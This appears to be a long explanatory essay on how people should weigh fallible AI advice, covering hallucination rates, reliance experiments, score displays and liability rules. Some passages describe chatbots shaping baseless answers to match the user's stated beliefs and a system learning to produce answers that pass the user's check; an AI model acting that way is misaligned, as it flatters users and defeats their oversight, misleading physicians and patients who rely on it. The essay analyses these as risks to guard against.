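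Suppose the true answer lies between −1 and 1, and the user's own estimate may be off by up to 0.5. An invented answer in the middle of the range is consistent with what she knows half the time, but one at either end is consistent only a quarter of the time. If she chose at random between two answers whenever both were consistent with her knowledge, an uninformed chatbot would give answers near the middle.

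She can remove this incentive by favoring the more extreme answer when both are plausible. Suppose she picks a plausible invented answer 42 percent of the time when it is in the middle and 83 percent of the time when it is at the end. An invented answer then has a 21 percent chance of being picked overall, whether it is in the middle or at the end. The uninformed chatbot gains nothing by shifting its answers toward her beliefs, so they can have the same distribution as true ones.

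Real users probably don't reward surprising answers this way. Sharma and colleagues (2024), cited by Hörner and Onuchic, found that people give higher ratings to answers that match their beliefs. Even in the model, an uninformed chatbot can favor answers the user finds plausible if true answers are concentrated in the middle of the range, or if the user's own knowledge makes some answers less likely without ruling them out. Reputation can have the same effect. If the user thinks one chatbot has a 75 percent chance of being the informed one, that chatbot answers only from the middle third of the range when it is uninformed. The less trusted chatbot still uses the whole range.

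An answer from the more trusted chatbot that falls outside the middle third must therefore be sound. A user who followed the worst-case rule would discount it, even though in this setting it is the most reliable advice she gets.

The effect on the physician depends on what she already expects. At a base rate of 30 percent, surgery would help most patients, so a system that gives plausible answers when it lacks information would give an all-clear. She could then tolerate a hallucination rate of up to 26 percent. At a base rate of 60 percent, the same system would give a warning instead, so every all-clear would be reliable and she could follow it at any hallucination rate. At a hallucination rate of 20 percent, the all-clears would be worth 3.2 per patient, but she would ignore them under the worst-case rule, because its limit at that base rate is 7 percent.

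A system may also lean toward an opinion that the physician has already expressed. Suppose, as before, that she is right 85 percent of the time on her own and the system hallucinates 20 percent of the time. If its baseless answers always agree with her, an answer that agrees has a 23 percent chance of being baseless, compared with 13 percent if they are coin tosses. An answer that disagrees is certain to be sound, whereas with coin tosses it had a 45 percent chance of being baseless. She should then check the answers that agree with her, which reverses the earlier advice. Asking the system before revealing her opinion would be simpler. Dworczak and Smolin likewise note that the user in their model would never want to share her private information with the AI.

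### When caution is worth its price

The worst-case rule changes the physician's decision to follow unchecked all-clears only if the hallucination rate is between 21 and 41 percent. At the 5 percent rate measured on the test with few rare cases, she should follow them even if every baseless answer is wrong. At the 25 percent rate that applies to her own patients, following them gains 2.75 per patient if baseless answers are right half the time and loses 1.50 if they are always wrong. She should refuse only if she thinks the probability of the worst case is more than 65 percent. At a 35 percent rate, the gain would be 1.05 and the loss 4.90, so she should refuse if she thinks that probability is more than 18 percent.

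A defender of the rule would answer that she has no basis for such a probability. That is a good reply when the system is new or the kind of patient is unfamiliar, especially if she can't check the answer or undo the operation. It is also good when someone has a motive to mislead her, as with the foreign propaganda in NPR's test of chatbots. It is much weaker once she has a record of the system's past errors. If she has followed up 200 patients and found that false all-clears are rare, she has evidence about the direction of the errors, and assuming the worst would mean ignoring it.

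The physician can also choose something in between. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) examine how a planner should limit an AI that decides whom to treat and may not share the planner's aims. As the planner accepts more risk, the AI is allowed to decide first about people whose outcomes are most uncertain, and later about those whose outcomes are more predictable. The physician's limits follow the same pattern. In the worst case, she can tolerate a hallucination rate of up to 50 percent for borderline patients with a base rate of 10 percent, but only 7 percent at a base rate of 60 percent.

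Caution can mean giving up large gains. In the April 2026 version of the paper, Fudenberg and Liang describe a case in which any improvement in the best outcome worsens the worst outcome by the same amount. An earlier version, *Friend or Foe* (2025), identifies policies that suit a planner who gives the worst case some, but not all, of the weight. If the physician gave equal weight to the coin-toss and worst-case payoffs, she could tolerate a hallucination rate of 27 percent.

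Where checking is possible, it protects her better than refusing to trust the system. If the check again costs 1 unit and exposes 80 percent of baseless all-clears, then in the worst case she should check all-clears at any hallucination rate between about 3 and 52 percent. At a rate of 20 percent, checking guarantees her 3.9 per patient, compared with 0.2 for following all-clears unchecked and nothing for ignoring the system. These figures hold only if the check works as well on misleading answers as on random ones. A system that had learned to give answers that pass her check would lower the detection probability. At a hallucination rate of 20 percent, she would lose money by checking if that probability fell below about 8 percent.

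## How people respond to fallible advice and what to show them

The calculations so far assume that the physician acts on the numbers, but in experiments people often don't. Some keep following a poor system because they don't know how poor it is, and others overrule a good one because they overestimate their own judgement. A designer can influence both groups by changing what the system shows them, but first has to find out which mistake people are making.

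### Two ways to rely badly

How often people follow wrong advice is a poor measure of their judgement, because even a sensible user sometimes follows it. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman (2024) instead compare people's performance with that of a rational decision-maker who has the same information. They split the shortfall into the loss from following the advice too often or too rarely overall and the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad.

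Suppose a user and an AI system disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. The system is right on 80 percent of the 60 familiar questions but on only 30 percent of the 40 unusual ones. The user does best by following it on the familiar questions and ignoring it on the unusual ones, which gives 48 + 28 = 76 right answers. A user who can't tell the two kinds apart and follows half the advice on each kind gets 50.

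A rational user who also had to follow the advice exactly 50 times would follow it only on familiar questions and get 70 right. So of the 26 correct answers that the real user loses, 6 come from following the advice too rarely and 20 from following it on the wrong questions.

| User | Right answers | Best possible at the same rate of following | Lost by following too often or too rarely | Lost by not telling good advice from bad |
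|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 50 answers at random | 50 | 70 | 6 | 20 |
| Follows all 100 answers | 60 | 60 | 16 | 0 |
| Follows 60 answers at random | 52 | 76 | 0 | 24 |

A warning can therefore backfire. If a user who followed every answer responds to the warning by rejecting 40 at random, her score drops from 60 to 52, even though she now follows advice at the ideal rate.

### Learning from errors and from error rates

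People do respond to errors they can see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in which 577 participants could use a generative AI system to make diagrams. The researchers made the system err 10, 30 or 50 percent of the time, on easier or harder diagrams. The design was incentive-compatible, meaning it was in participants' interest to choose according to their true preferences. The more errors participants saw, the less they used the system.

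Unexpectedly, errors on easy diagrams did not put people off significantly more than errors on hard ones. A person who fails at easy work will usually fail at hard work too, but this is less true of AI systems, whose abilities are uneven. The participants may have understood this, or they may have counted errors without considering difficulty. The six groups averaged fewer than 100 people each, so the experiment could also have missed a small difference.

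A botched diagram is easier to notice than an invented drug interaction. If the physician notices only half of a system's hallucinations, she will estimate from experience that the rate is half its true value. At a true rate of 50 percent, she would estimate 25 percent and wrongly keep following every all-clear.

Disclosing the error rate could correct this. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested disclosure with transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Participants read five transcripts and earned money for identifying the honest contestant. They then saw GPT-4's guess for each and could keep their own answer or switch. The researchers chose transcripts on which GPT-4 had been right 20, 40 or 60 percent of the time, and told only some participants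 how accurate it was.

Participants did significantly better with the 60 percent adviser than on their own, whether or not they knew its accuracy. The 40 percent adviser did not improve their results in either case. The 20 percent adviser was less accurate than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. Participants did significantly worse with its advice than on their own unless they knew its accuracy. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute the difference to expectations. Participants thought the AI was better at spotting lies than the two weaker advisers were, so only the accuracy figures for those two were news to them.

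The comparison between informed and uninformed participants is fair because both groups read the same transcripts. Comparing the three advisers is harder because each was assigned its own five transcripts. Even without advice, participants did worse than chance on the transcripts assigned to the 20 percent adviser, so the same liars seem to have fooled both people and GPT-4.

The disclosed rate was also exact for the five transcripts the participants saw, whereas a published rate seldom fits a user's own questions that well. A single rate can correct how often people follow the advice, but it doesn't help them tell which answers are wrong.

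People who choose to use an AI system may be especially inclined to accept its advice. In another lie-detection experiment, published by von Schenk and colleagues in 2024, participants did not know that the algorithm was right 67 percent of the time. Only a minority chose to use it, and according to Bhattacharya and colleagues, those who did almost always followed its predictions.

### Warnings, sources and explanations

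A notice that the AI can make mistakes contains even less information than an error rate. In one study that Blanchard and colleagues review, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, information about sources made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

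Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better. In a study of three kinds of task, they helped people detect errors and choose which advice to follow. The user in the example of 100 disagreements lacks this information. If she learned that the system is weak on unusual questions, and could recognize such questions, her score could rise from 50 to 76.

Source citations also reduced reliance on wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that citations make checking easier, which means a lower *k* in the physician's model. Explanations, however, increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. An explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

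Most of these studies measured only reliance, so it is unclear whether people who rejected a wrong answer doubted it, looked it up, or had started rejecting more answers of every kind. Bo and colleagues, for example, gave 400 people advice from a language model on law school admission questions and numerical estimates. The advice came with a disclaimer, with uncertain passages highlighted, or with the answer left implicit. Blanchard and colleagues classify the experiment as measuring reliance but not skepticism or checking, so it can't show whether highlighting led anyone to look something up.

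Researchers could record whether people open a source or revise an answer. Asking them to rate the system is a poor substitute. In a comparison of AI-based and ordinary search, people shopping for a car were more satisfied with the AI version even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

### Doctors who discount the AI

Some people trusted a bad lie detector, but experts can make the opposite mistake and distrust good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) had professional radiologists assess the same cases with and without an AI system's predictions. For some cases, the radiologists were more accurate without the prediction.

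A later paper by two of the same researchers and a third, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, summarizes the radiologists' behavior in two numbers. Let *x* be the probability of disease according to the AI, *s* the probability according to the radiologist alone, and *p* her final estimate. Converting each probability to log-odds, log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], gives

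log-odds(*p*) = *b* × log-odds(*x*) + *c* × log-odds(*s*).

At a base rate of 50 percent, a rational doctor whose evidence was independent of the AI's would give the AI and their own view a weight of 1 each. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.87 for their own view.

For example, suppose a radiologist estimates the risk of disease at 20 percent and the AI estimates it at 95 percent. With both weights at 1, the combined estimate is 83 percent. With the estimated weights it is 39 percent, so she would conclude that the patient is probably healthy.

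Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the weights for members of the public who checked facts with AI help, and got 0.8 for the AI and 1.6 for their own view. In the same example, these weights give 53 percent, which is also far too low, but mostly because people overrated their own information. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are more open to advice but overestimate themselves, though two experiments on different tasks can't establish this.

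Weights of 1 are too high when the doctor and the AI rely on the same evidence, such as the same X-ray. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, study people who overlook this, a mistake called correlation neglect, and cite the radiology experiment as evidence that it happens. In their example, a disease affects one patient in 1,000, and the doctor and the AI each detect 70 percent of cases and raise a false alarm for 1 percent of healthy patients. The probability of disease is 6.5 percent after one positive finding and 83 percent after two independent ones.

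But if the AI only repeats what the doctor saw, the second finding adds nothing, and the probability is still 6.5 percent. A doctor who treats the findings as independent would believe the probability was 83 percent and might order a risky treatment.

Doctors can make two errors with an AI's advice: giving it too little weight, and counting the same evidence twice when they and the AI both relied on it. These errors can partly offset each other when the doctor and the AI agree. Training doctors to trust the AI more could therefore make some decisions worse, unless they also learn which evidence they and the AI have both used.

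### Choosing which cases the AI should decide

A designer can improve decisions without knowing which of these mistakes people make. Agarwal and colleagues use a single curve, *R*(*x*), which gives the probability that a person decides correctly after learning the AI's estimate *x* of the probability that a statement is true. They call the curve a sufficient statistic because, under their assumptions, nothing else about people's behavior affects the best design.

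If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The designer compares this with *R*(*x*) and gives each case to whoever is more likely to be right. The estimates below come from their fact-checking experiment.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | Person who sees the probability is right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
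| 81% | 81% | 79% |

The AI should decide the first and third kinds of case, and people should decide the second. A perfectly rational person who saw the AI's probability would never do worse than the AI, because she could always follow it. Automation is useful here only because people overrule the AI when they shouldn't.

A designer can use the same curve to decide whether to reveal the exact probability. Suppose scores of 24 and 81 percent are equally common. People who see the exact score are right 76 percent of the time on average. If the designer showed only the average of the two scores, 52.5 percent, people would be right about 63 percent of the time. Revealing the exact score is best whenever the curve is convex, meaning that the average of *R* at two scores is at least as high as *R* at their average. The curve could bend the other way if a confident score made people stop thinking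 for themselves, and then hiding part of the information would help.

In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 people recruited online each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. They saw GPT-4o's probability for each statement and could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and accurate probability estimates raised their chance of winning another $20. The resulting curve was approximately convex. It implied that the AI should decide when its probability was below 33 or above 69 percent, and that people should see the exact probability otherwise.

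Agarwal and colleagues then tested five policies on 2,000 new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under every policy. The times in the table count automated statements as zero.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide and see the exact score | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
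| People decide and see one of three scores | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its score | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its score | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3 percent of the time. People added about 1.6 percentage points when they decided only the uncertain cases. A score near 50 percent gives people little information, so showing it in those cases added just 0.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The policy without scores also took four seconds less per statement, partly because the AI decides slightly more cases under it. Someone who valued the time would probably prefer that policy.

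The predictions were close, but people without the AI did better than the curve implied, probably because the statements on which the AI is confident are also easier for people. That violates the assumption that only the probability matters.

Overconfidence accounted for most of the lost accuracy. Of the statements that first-stage participants called certainly false, 29 percent were true. In an analysis they had not preregistered, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, whereas making them respond properly to the AI would add only 0.1. Effort mattered less. People spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was undecided, but this only slightly affected the quality of their information.

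A designer can reuse the curve when the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues applied it to GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, which agreed with the official answers on 86.4 percent of 5,000 sampled statements. The best policy would still leave 13.9 percent of the statements to people, but doing so would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. If people saw the score and decided every statement themselves, accuracy would fall to 83 percent.

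These predictions are untested and assume that people would respond to Sol's scores as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024. The researchers also examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors and attributed 12 to official answers that were wrong or ambiguous. Sol's true accuracy is therefore probably well above 86 percent, which makes people's small remaining advantage even less certain.

A designer would have to estimate the physician's average payoff, rather than her accuracy, at each level of AI confidence, because the harm of operating after a false all-clear is nine times the benefit of operating after a correct one. The method allows this as long as the payoff, like accuracy, depends only on the probability she sees.

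### Showing categories instead of exact scores

In lending and medicine, liability or regulation often requires a person to make the final decision, so the AI can't decide cases on its own even when its confidence is high. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose showing people a few categories instead of the AI's exact score. The designer chooses the boundaries between categories so that people who would misuse the exact score are more likely to decide correctly.

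Suppose an AI system scores loan applicants by their probability of repaying. The scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and already reflect everything the loan officer knows. If turning down someone who would repay is as bad as approving someone who wouldn't, she should approve everyone above 50. But she gives too much weight to her poor impression of the applicants and approves only those above 70. Of 100 applicants, she turns down the 20 who score between 50 and 70, and 12 of them would have repaid. Approving those 20 would have meant 8 mistakes instead of 12.

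Now the system shows her only whether a score is above 50. Scores above 50 average 75, which is high enough for her, so she approves all of these applicants and makes 4 fewer mistakes per 100.

Coarser information can also increase mistakes. A more stubborn officer who requires a score of 80 would reject everyone if shown only a 75. With exact scores, she would have approved the 20 applicants above 80. Rejecting them turns away 18 who would have repaid and avoids 2 bad loans, a net increase of 16 mistakes. In this example, the categories reduce mistakes overall only if fewer than one officer in five is this stubborn.

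Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the best single boundary is approximately the score at which someone who knew only the AI's score would change her decision. This holds if a small shift in the boundary would hardly change who follows the message, and if those who follow it are typical of everyone. When both mistakes are equally bad, the boundary is 50 percent. The physician should operate only if the risk of harm is below 10 percent, so the message she sees should show whether the AI's estimate is below 10 percent.

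They tested the idea on 149 loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each specialist judged real applications from the lender Home Credit, ten in each of five conditions, and earned 10 cents per correct decision on top of a fixed payment. An applicant's actual repayment record determined the right answer.

Specialists were right 67.8 percent of the time without AI help and 69.8 percent when they saw the exact score. When they saw only whether the score was above or below 50, they were right 73.8 percent of the time and decided about 7 percent faster than with the exact score. A boundary of 30 or 70 did not help (68.8 and 66.6 percent right, respectively), so simplicity alone doesn't explain the gain.

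The 4-point advantage over the exact score is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 7 points. It falls to 2.9 points after adjusting for differences between the applications. Even with the best display, the specialists were 8 points less accurate than the AI alone, which would have been right 82 percent of the time. They overruled the AI even though they had no useful information that it lacked.

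Men gained nearly four times as much from AI help as women, although both did about equally well without it. When Dreyfuss and Hoong offered a choice of display, 69 of the 149 specialists wanted the exact score, 45 wanted two categories and 35 wanted no AI at all. A statistical model predicted that choosing a boundary for each person would add another 2.5 points, but the researchers had not yet tested this.

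Categories neither helped nor hurt in the fact-checking experiment, where people who saw one of three scores did as well as those who saw the exact score. Unlike the loan specialists, the fact-checkers were amateurs and could find information that the AI lacked. They also saw the average probability for each category rather than a message about which side of a boundary the probability was on. Because the experiments differ in all these ways, they can't show which difference matters.

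Another way to counteract people's distrust would be to exaggerate the score, for example by showing 95 percent instead of 85. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the benefit may fade once people learn that the scores are inaccurate. A message that a score is above 50 percent leaves out information but is true, so people have no reason to stop believing it as they gain experience.

### When a person with AI does better or worse than either alone

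According to Amin and colleagues, the benefit of AI help equals the value of the information it adds minus the loss from combining that information badly with one's own. A perfectly rational person combines the two without loss, so seeing the AI's answer can never make her decisions worse on average. Other people can lose more from combining the information badly than they gain from having it, which makes the benefit negative.

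Their model measures the quality of information by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. Let *τ*₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, *τ*ₕ that of the person's own information and *τ*ₐ that of the AI's. The overlap, *λ*, is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. She exhibits correlation neglect, so she treats the AI's estimate as independent of hers. The average squared errors are then

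- 1/(*τ*₀ + *τ*ₕ) for the person alone,
- 1/(*τ*₀ + *τ*ₐ) for the AI alone, and
- 1/*T* + 2*λτ*ₐ/*T*² for the person with the AI, where *T* = *τ*₀ + *τ*ₕ + *τ*ₐ.

The last term is the cost of overlap. It is zero if the AI knows only things that the person doesn't.

In the example of the physician choosing a drug dose, the right dose again has a standard deviation of 20 milligrams. If the error in her own reading of the patient has the same standard deviation, and she already has 60 percent of the AI's information, the typical errors (the square roots of the averages above) are as follows.

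| Typical error in the AI's reading (mg) | Physician alone (mg) | AI alone (mg) | Physician with AI (mg) | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 14.1 | 18.3 | 14.2 | Physician alone |
| 22 | 14.1 | 14.9 | 13.9 | Physician with AI |
| 16 | 14.1 | 12.6 | 13.2 | AI alone |

A weak system makes her decisions slightly worse, because she counts her own evidence twice and learns little from the system. A system about as good as she is improves her decisions. A much better system also helps, but she would do better to leave the decision to it.

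In general, AI help always improves on the person alone if she has less than half of the AI's information already. With more overlap, it helps only if *τ*ₐ is greater than (2*λ* − 1)(*τ*₀ + *τ*ₕ). The range in which the person with AI beats both alternatives shrinks as overlap grows, and disappears when *λ* reaches

1/2 + *τ*ₕ/[2(*τ*₀ + *τ*ₕ)].

For the physician, this is 75 percent. Beyond that point, she or the AI should decide alone, whichever has more precise information. With an overlap of only 25 percent, working together remains best until the AI's precision is about 2.6 times hers.

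Amin and colleagues conclude that the AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people keep using it in the same way. But people may learn to allow for overlap, which would extend the range in which they add something. The model also assumes that the person knows exactly how precise the AI is. Someone who discounted its advice as heavily as the radiologists did would lose accuracy even without any overlap. In the model, errors are ordinary noise, so its thresholds don't apply directly to a system that is usually exact but occasionally invents a dose.

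### From probabilities to fluent text

The radiology, fact-checking and loan experiments all used systems that give a probability for the answer to a yes-or-no question. A chatbot's summary of a patient's record may contain dozens of claims and no probability for any of them. The findings about weights, automation thresholds and score categories may therefore not apply to ordinary chatbot answers.

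A useful probability is hard to get even for a single claim. In the fact-checking experiment, the researchers took the probabilities that GPT-4o assigned to "true" and "false" as its next word, then adjusted them to match the correct answers for about 42,000 statements. When they instead asked GPT-4o how likely each statement was to be true, its accuracy fell from 73.3 to 67.5 percent, barely better than calling every statement true. Next-word probabilities are not readily available for newer reasoning models, so a designer usually has to ask the model for an estimate. Few organizations have thousands of past answers they could use to correct that estimate.

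Wording also matters more when the advice is text. The curve *R*(*x*) describes people who respond only to a probability, and Agarwal and colleagues displayed plain numbers partly to avoid the effects of wording. A polished paragraph could persuade a reader far more than its chance of being right justifies.

Categories look easier to adapt. A legal research tool could mark each citation as found or not found in a database, and a detector like Singha's can flag doubtful answers. The designer would still have to measure how often people decide correctly after seeing each mark, because a lawyer might treat "found" as proof that the case supports the argument.

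The findings on warnings, sources, explanations and visible errors apply more directly, since most come from studies of people using generative systems. The lie-detection experiment falls in between, because its advice came from a language model but each answer was a choice among three contestants.

Talking with a chatbot can also introduce errors. In a test that Blanchard and colleagues describe, members of the public used leading chatbots to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios. They identified the relevant conditions less often than the chatbots did on their own, and no more often than people using their ordinary resources. A hospital that wants to know whether a chatbot helps its patients therefore has to measure the decisions patients make with it, because a chatbot could be accurate on its own and still not help them.

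## How liability and markets shape the rate and the checking

Developers decide how much to spend on accuracy, so the hallucination rate is partly a business decision. How much they spend and how much users check both depend on who pays when bad advice causes harm and on whether customers leave a supplier after a bad answer.

### Who pays for a harmful operation

De Chiara and colleagues compare two main rules. Under operator liability, the physician compensates the patient. Under developer liability, the firm that built the system pays if the physician operated on the system's all-clear, but she pays if she operated without the system or against its warning. In the running example, the patient loses 60 units from a harmful operation and the physician loses 40 in reputation. She bears the 40 under either rule, so the rules differ only in who bears the 60.

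If she counts a loss of 100, she checks all-clears when reliability is between 0.284 and 0.915. If she counts a loss of 40, that range shifts to between 0.10 and 0.30.

| Hallucination rate | All-clears under operator liability | All-clears under developer liability |
|---|---|---|
| Below 8.5% | Follow | Follow |
| 8.5–70% | Check | Follow |
| 70–72% | Check | Check |
| 72–90% | Ignore | Check |
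| Above 90% | Ignore | Ignore |

For a system of given quality, operator liability leads to the best decisions because the physician takes every loss into account. At a hallucination rate of 20 percent, developer liability leads her to skip the check, which raises the share of patients harmed from 0.6 to 3 percent. At 80 percent, she should ignore the system's all-clears, but developer liability leads her to check them and operate when they pass. She gains 0.70 per patient, but the developer pays an average of 1.44 in damages, so together they lose 0.74.

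A developer that foresees such losses can charge more than anyone will pay. At a rate of 50 percent, the physician would follow every all-clear without checking it. She would pay at most 3 units per patient for the system, but damages would average 4.50, so the developer would not sell. Under operator liability the system would sell, because she would check its all-clears and gain 1.90. With no liability it would also sell, but she would not check, and the patients' losses would exceed her gains by 1.50.

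De Chiara and colleagues also argue that developer liability can make users too cautious. They say a user who can pass on the damages knows she will not check the advice, so she fears for her reputation and chooses the safe action. Under operator liability, she would have checked and gone ahead. This does not seem possible in their model. If acting on an all-clear she has checked is worthwhile when she bears all the harm, it is worth even more when the developer bears part of it, so she would do better to check than to decline.

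### Accuracy that users cannot see

Operator liability has a different weakness, because a developer that owes no damages will invest in accuracy only if doing so raises the price users will pay. Users know roughly how good the technology is, but they can't see what a particular firm has spent on better data or testing, so extra spending doesn't raise that price. In the model, the developer therefore invests nothing, and users expect this. A high price can't signal accuracy, because a firm that had invested nothing could charge the same.

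Developer liability gives the firm a reason to invest. It improves the system until the cost of a further unit of reliability equals the damages avoided, which are

*qH*/2 if the user follows all-clears unchecked, and (1 − *m*)*qH*/2 if she checks them.

For the physician's system, these come to 0.09 and 0.018 per percentage point. Without checks, each point is worth 0.17 in total, of which the developer gets 0.09 and the physician 0.08. The physician can't reward an improvement she doesn't see, so even a liable developer invests too little. Better checking weakens the incentive further, because the developer then pays for fewer mistakes.

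Whether developer or operator liability is better depends on how much it costs to improve accuracy. Suppose that lowering the hallucination rate by *x* percentage points costs 0.01*x*² per patient. A liable developer whose customers don't check would lower the rate by 4.5 points from 20 percent, and the system would be worth 4.16 per patient after that cost. Under operator liability, the rate would stay at 20 percent, but the physician would check, and the system would be worth 4.54. If improving accuracy cost half as much, a liable developer would lower the rate to 11 percent, and developer liability would be better, at 4.73.

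Which liability rule is better can also change as the technology improves. At a starting hallucination rate of 6 percent, the physician would follow all-clears unchecked under either rule, so developer liability sacrifices no checks and any investment it induces is a gain. De Chiara and colleagues prove that developer liability is always better once the technology is good enough, and that the switch comes before users stop checking. With the assumed cost of accuracy, the switch in the physician's case comes at a hallucination rate of about 15 percent, although under operator liability she would keep checking until the rate fell to 8.5 percent. In the paper's own numerical example, which has different stakes, the formulas put the switch at a reliability of about 65 percent.

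The conflict disappears for low-risk activities, such as an operation with a 5 percent base rate of harm. The physician operates after an all-clear whoever is liable, and she pays for harm herself if she ignores a warning. She therefore makes the same decisions under both rules, and only developer liability encourages investment.

### Shifting liability only after a check

A third rule makes the developer pay only if the user checked the answer. This gives the physician an extra reason to check, and she does so at hallucination rates between 7 and 90 percent. That range is wider than under either of the other rules, and wide enough that the rule can make users too cautious. At a rate of 8 percent, for example, she should follow all-clears without checking, but she checks them and cancels some helpful operations.

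The table compares the three rules, again assuming that an improvement of *x* points costs 0.01*x*² per patient. It includes everyone's gains and losses, so damages and the price of the system cancel out.

| Hallucination rate before investment | Operator liable | Developer liable | Developer liable only if the user checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.90 | 0 (not sold) | 1.97 |
| 20% | 4.54 | 4.16 | 4.61 |
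| 10% | 5.42 | 5.86 | 5.49 |
| 6% | 5.98 | 6.54 | 5.98 |

The conditional rule does slightly better than operator liability at the first three rates because the physician still checks and the developer invests a little. At 6 percent the physician stops checking, so the developer is no longer liable and has no reason to invest.

The main difficulty is proving in court that the user checked, and sometimes also what the check found. Suppose the physician's own loss were 30 instead of 40 and the court couldn't see the result of her check. If the check exposed a hallucination, operating would still be worth 10 − 0.3 × 30 = 1 to her, so she would operate and leave the developer to pay. The rule can also reward useless checks. At a 5 percent base rate and a 20 percent hallucination rate, an all-clear gives the physician expected damages of 0.35, so a token check that never finds anything would be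 worthwhile for her if it cost less than that.

Dividing the damages is another compromise. If the physician and the developer each paid half, she would check at hallucination rates above about 15 percent, but the developer would also have half the incentive to invest. De Chiara and colleagues find no single best division, because giving the user a larger share improves her decisions but weakens the developer's incentive. Their results also assume that whoever is liable can pay, and a small developer facing many claims might not be able to.

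These compromises would be unnecessary if users could see how accurate each system was. Developers could then charge for improvements, and operator liability would lead to the best investment as well as the best checking. In the 20 percent case, the system would be worth 4.73, more than under any rule in the table. A trustworthy test result could therefore partly replace a liability rule, if it measured reliability on the user's own kind of question.

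### The threat of losing customers

A firm that owes no damages may still spend money on accuracy to keep its customers. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models companies that buy answers from the maker of a language model, check them and resell them. A company selling a legal assistant built on another firm's chatbot would be an example. Customers see the price and know which model the reseller uses, but not how carefully it checks.

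If the model hallucinates at a rate *h*₀ and the reseller puts in effort *e*, the customer receives hallucinations at the rate

*h* = *h*₀ exp(−*βe*),

where *β* measures how well checking works. Effort costs *c*(*e*), and the cost rises faster as effort increases. A customer who receives a hallucination leaves for good. By skipping its checks, the reseller saves *c*(*e*) now but raises the chance of losing the customer by *h*₀ − *h*. According to the paper, it keeps checking if

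*c*(*e*) ≤ *δ*(*h*₀ − *h*)*W*,

where *W* is the future profit from a customer who stays and *δ* is the weight the reseller gives to the next period. *W* has to come from somewhere, so the price must include a profit margin even though resellers compete. If one of them cut its price to cost, it would have nothing to lose by cheating.

In the paper's numerical example, *h*₀ is 20 percent, *β* is 0.7, *δ* is 0.95 and effort costs *e*²/8. One unit of effort costs 0.125 and lowers the hallucination rate to about 10 percent. Under the paper's condition, each customer must be worth at least 1.31, which requires a price of 0.36.

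That price appears to be too low. The condition compares full effort with none, but a reseller can also check a little less carefully without anyone noticing. At a price of 0.36, it earns the most with an effort of about 0.55, so customers would receive hallucinations almost 14 percent of the time. The threat of lost business can still make one unit of effort the most profitable choice, but each customer would have to be worth 3.8 and the price would have to be about 0.72, twice as high.

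Iyidogan and Ozkes also find that resellers check more when a larger share of their customers have a lot to lose, as in law and medicine. In their example, once such customers exceed 26 percent of the market, resellers also switch to a more expensive model that hallucinates less. Checking effort levels off at about 1.97. They say this level brings the hallucination rate below 2 percent, but their formula gives about 5 percent for the cheaper model and 3 percent for the better one. All customers get the same service, so a physician using a general chatbot that many people use for entertainment would get less checking than her stakes justify.

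### When the threat fails

If customers buy only once, a reseller has no future business to protect, and the model predicts no checking. A more common problem is that users don't recognize hallucinations, although Iyidogan and Ozkes assume they always do. The physician usually would not. Only 3 of the 20 baseless answers in the earlier table lead to visible harm. The others are right by luck or are false warnings that turn patients away from surgery, and nobody finds out that it would have helped them. The physician can therefore detect at most 15 percent of the hallucinations from outcomes.

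This makes careful service much more expensive. In the example, customers with low stakes value answers of that quality at 0.75 each, and customers with high stakes value them at 1.71.

| Share of hallucinations that customers recognize | Price needed for one unit of effort | Customers willing to pay it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.72 | Both groups |
| 50% | 0.91 | High stakes only |
| 43% | 0.97 | High stakes only |
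| 15% | 1.79 | Neither group |

The 43 percent row shows what the physician would achieve by checking her all-clears. Her checks would expose 8 of the 10 baseless ones, and she would discover some of the rest through the harm they caused. Operator liability and the threat of lost business can support each other, because a user who checks to avoid paying damages also learns when to change supplier. Under developer liability, she would skip the checks and rarely find a reason to switch.

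### An experiment with hidden quality

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how users respond when they can't tell good AI systems from bad ones. The 330 participants judged skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews, in ten rounds each. In every round they could decide themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent. Participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each round whether the answer had been right.

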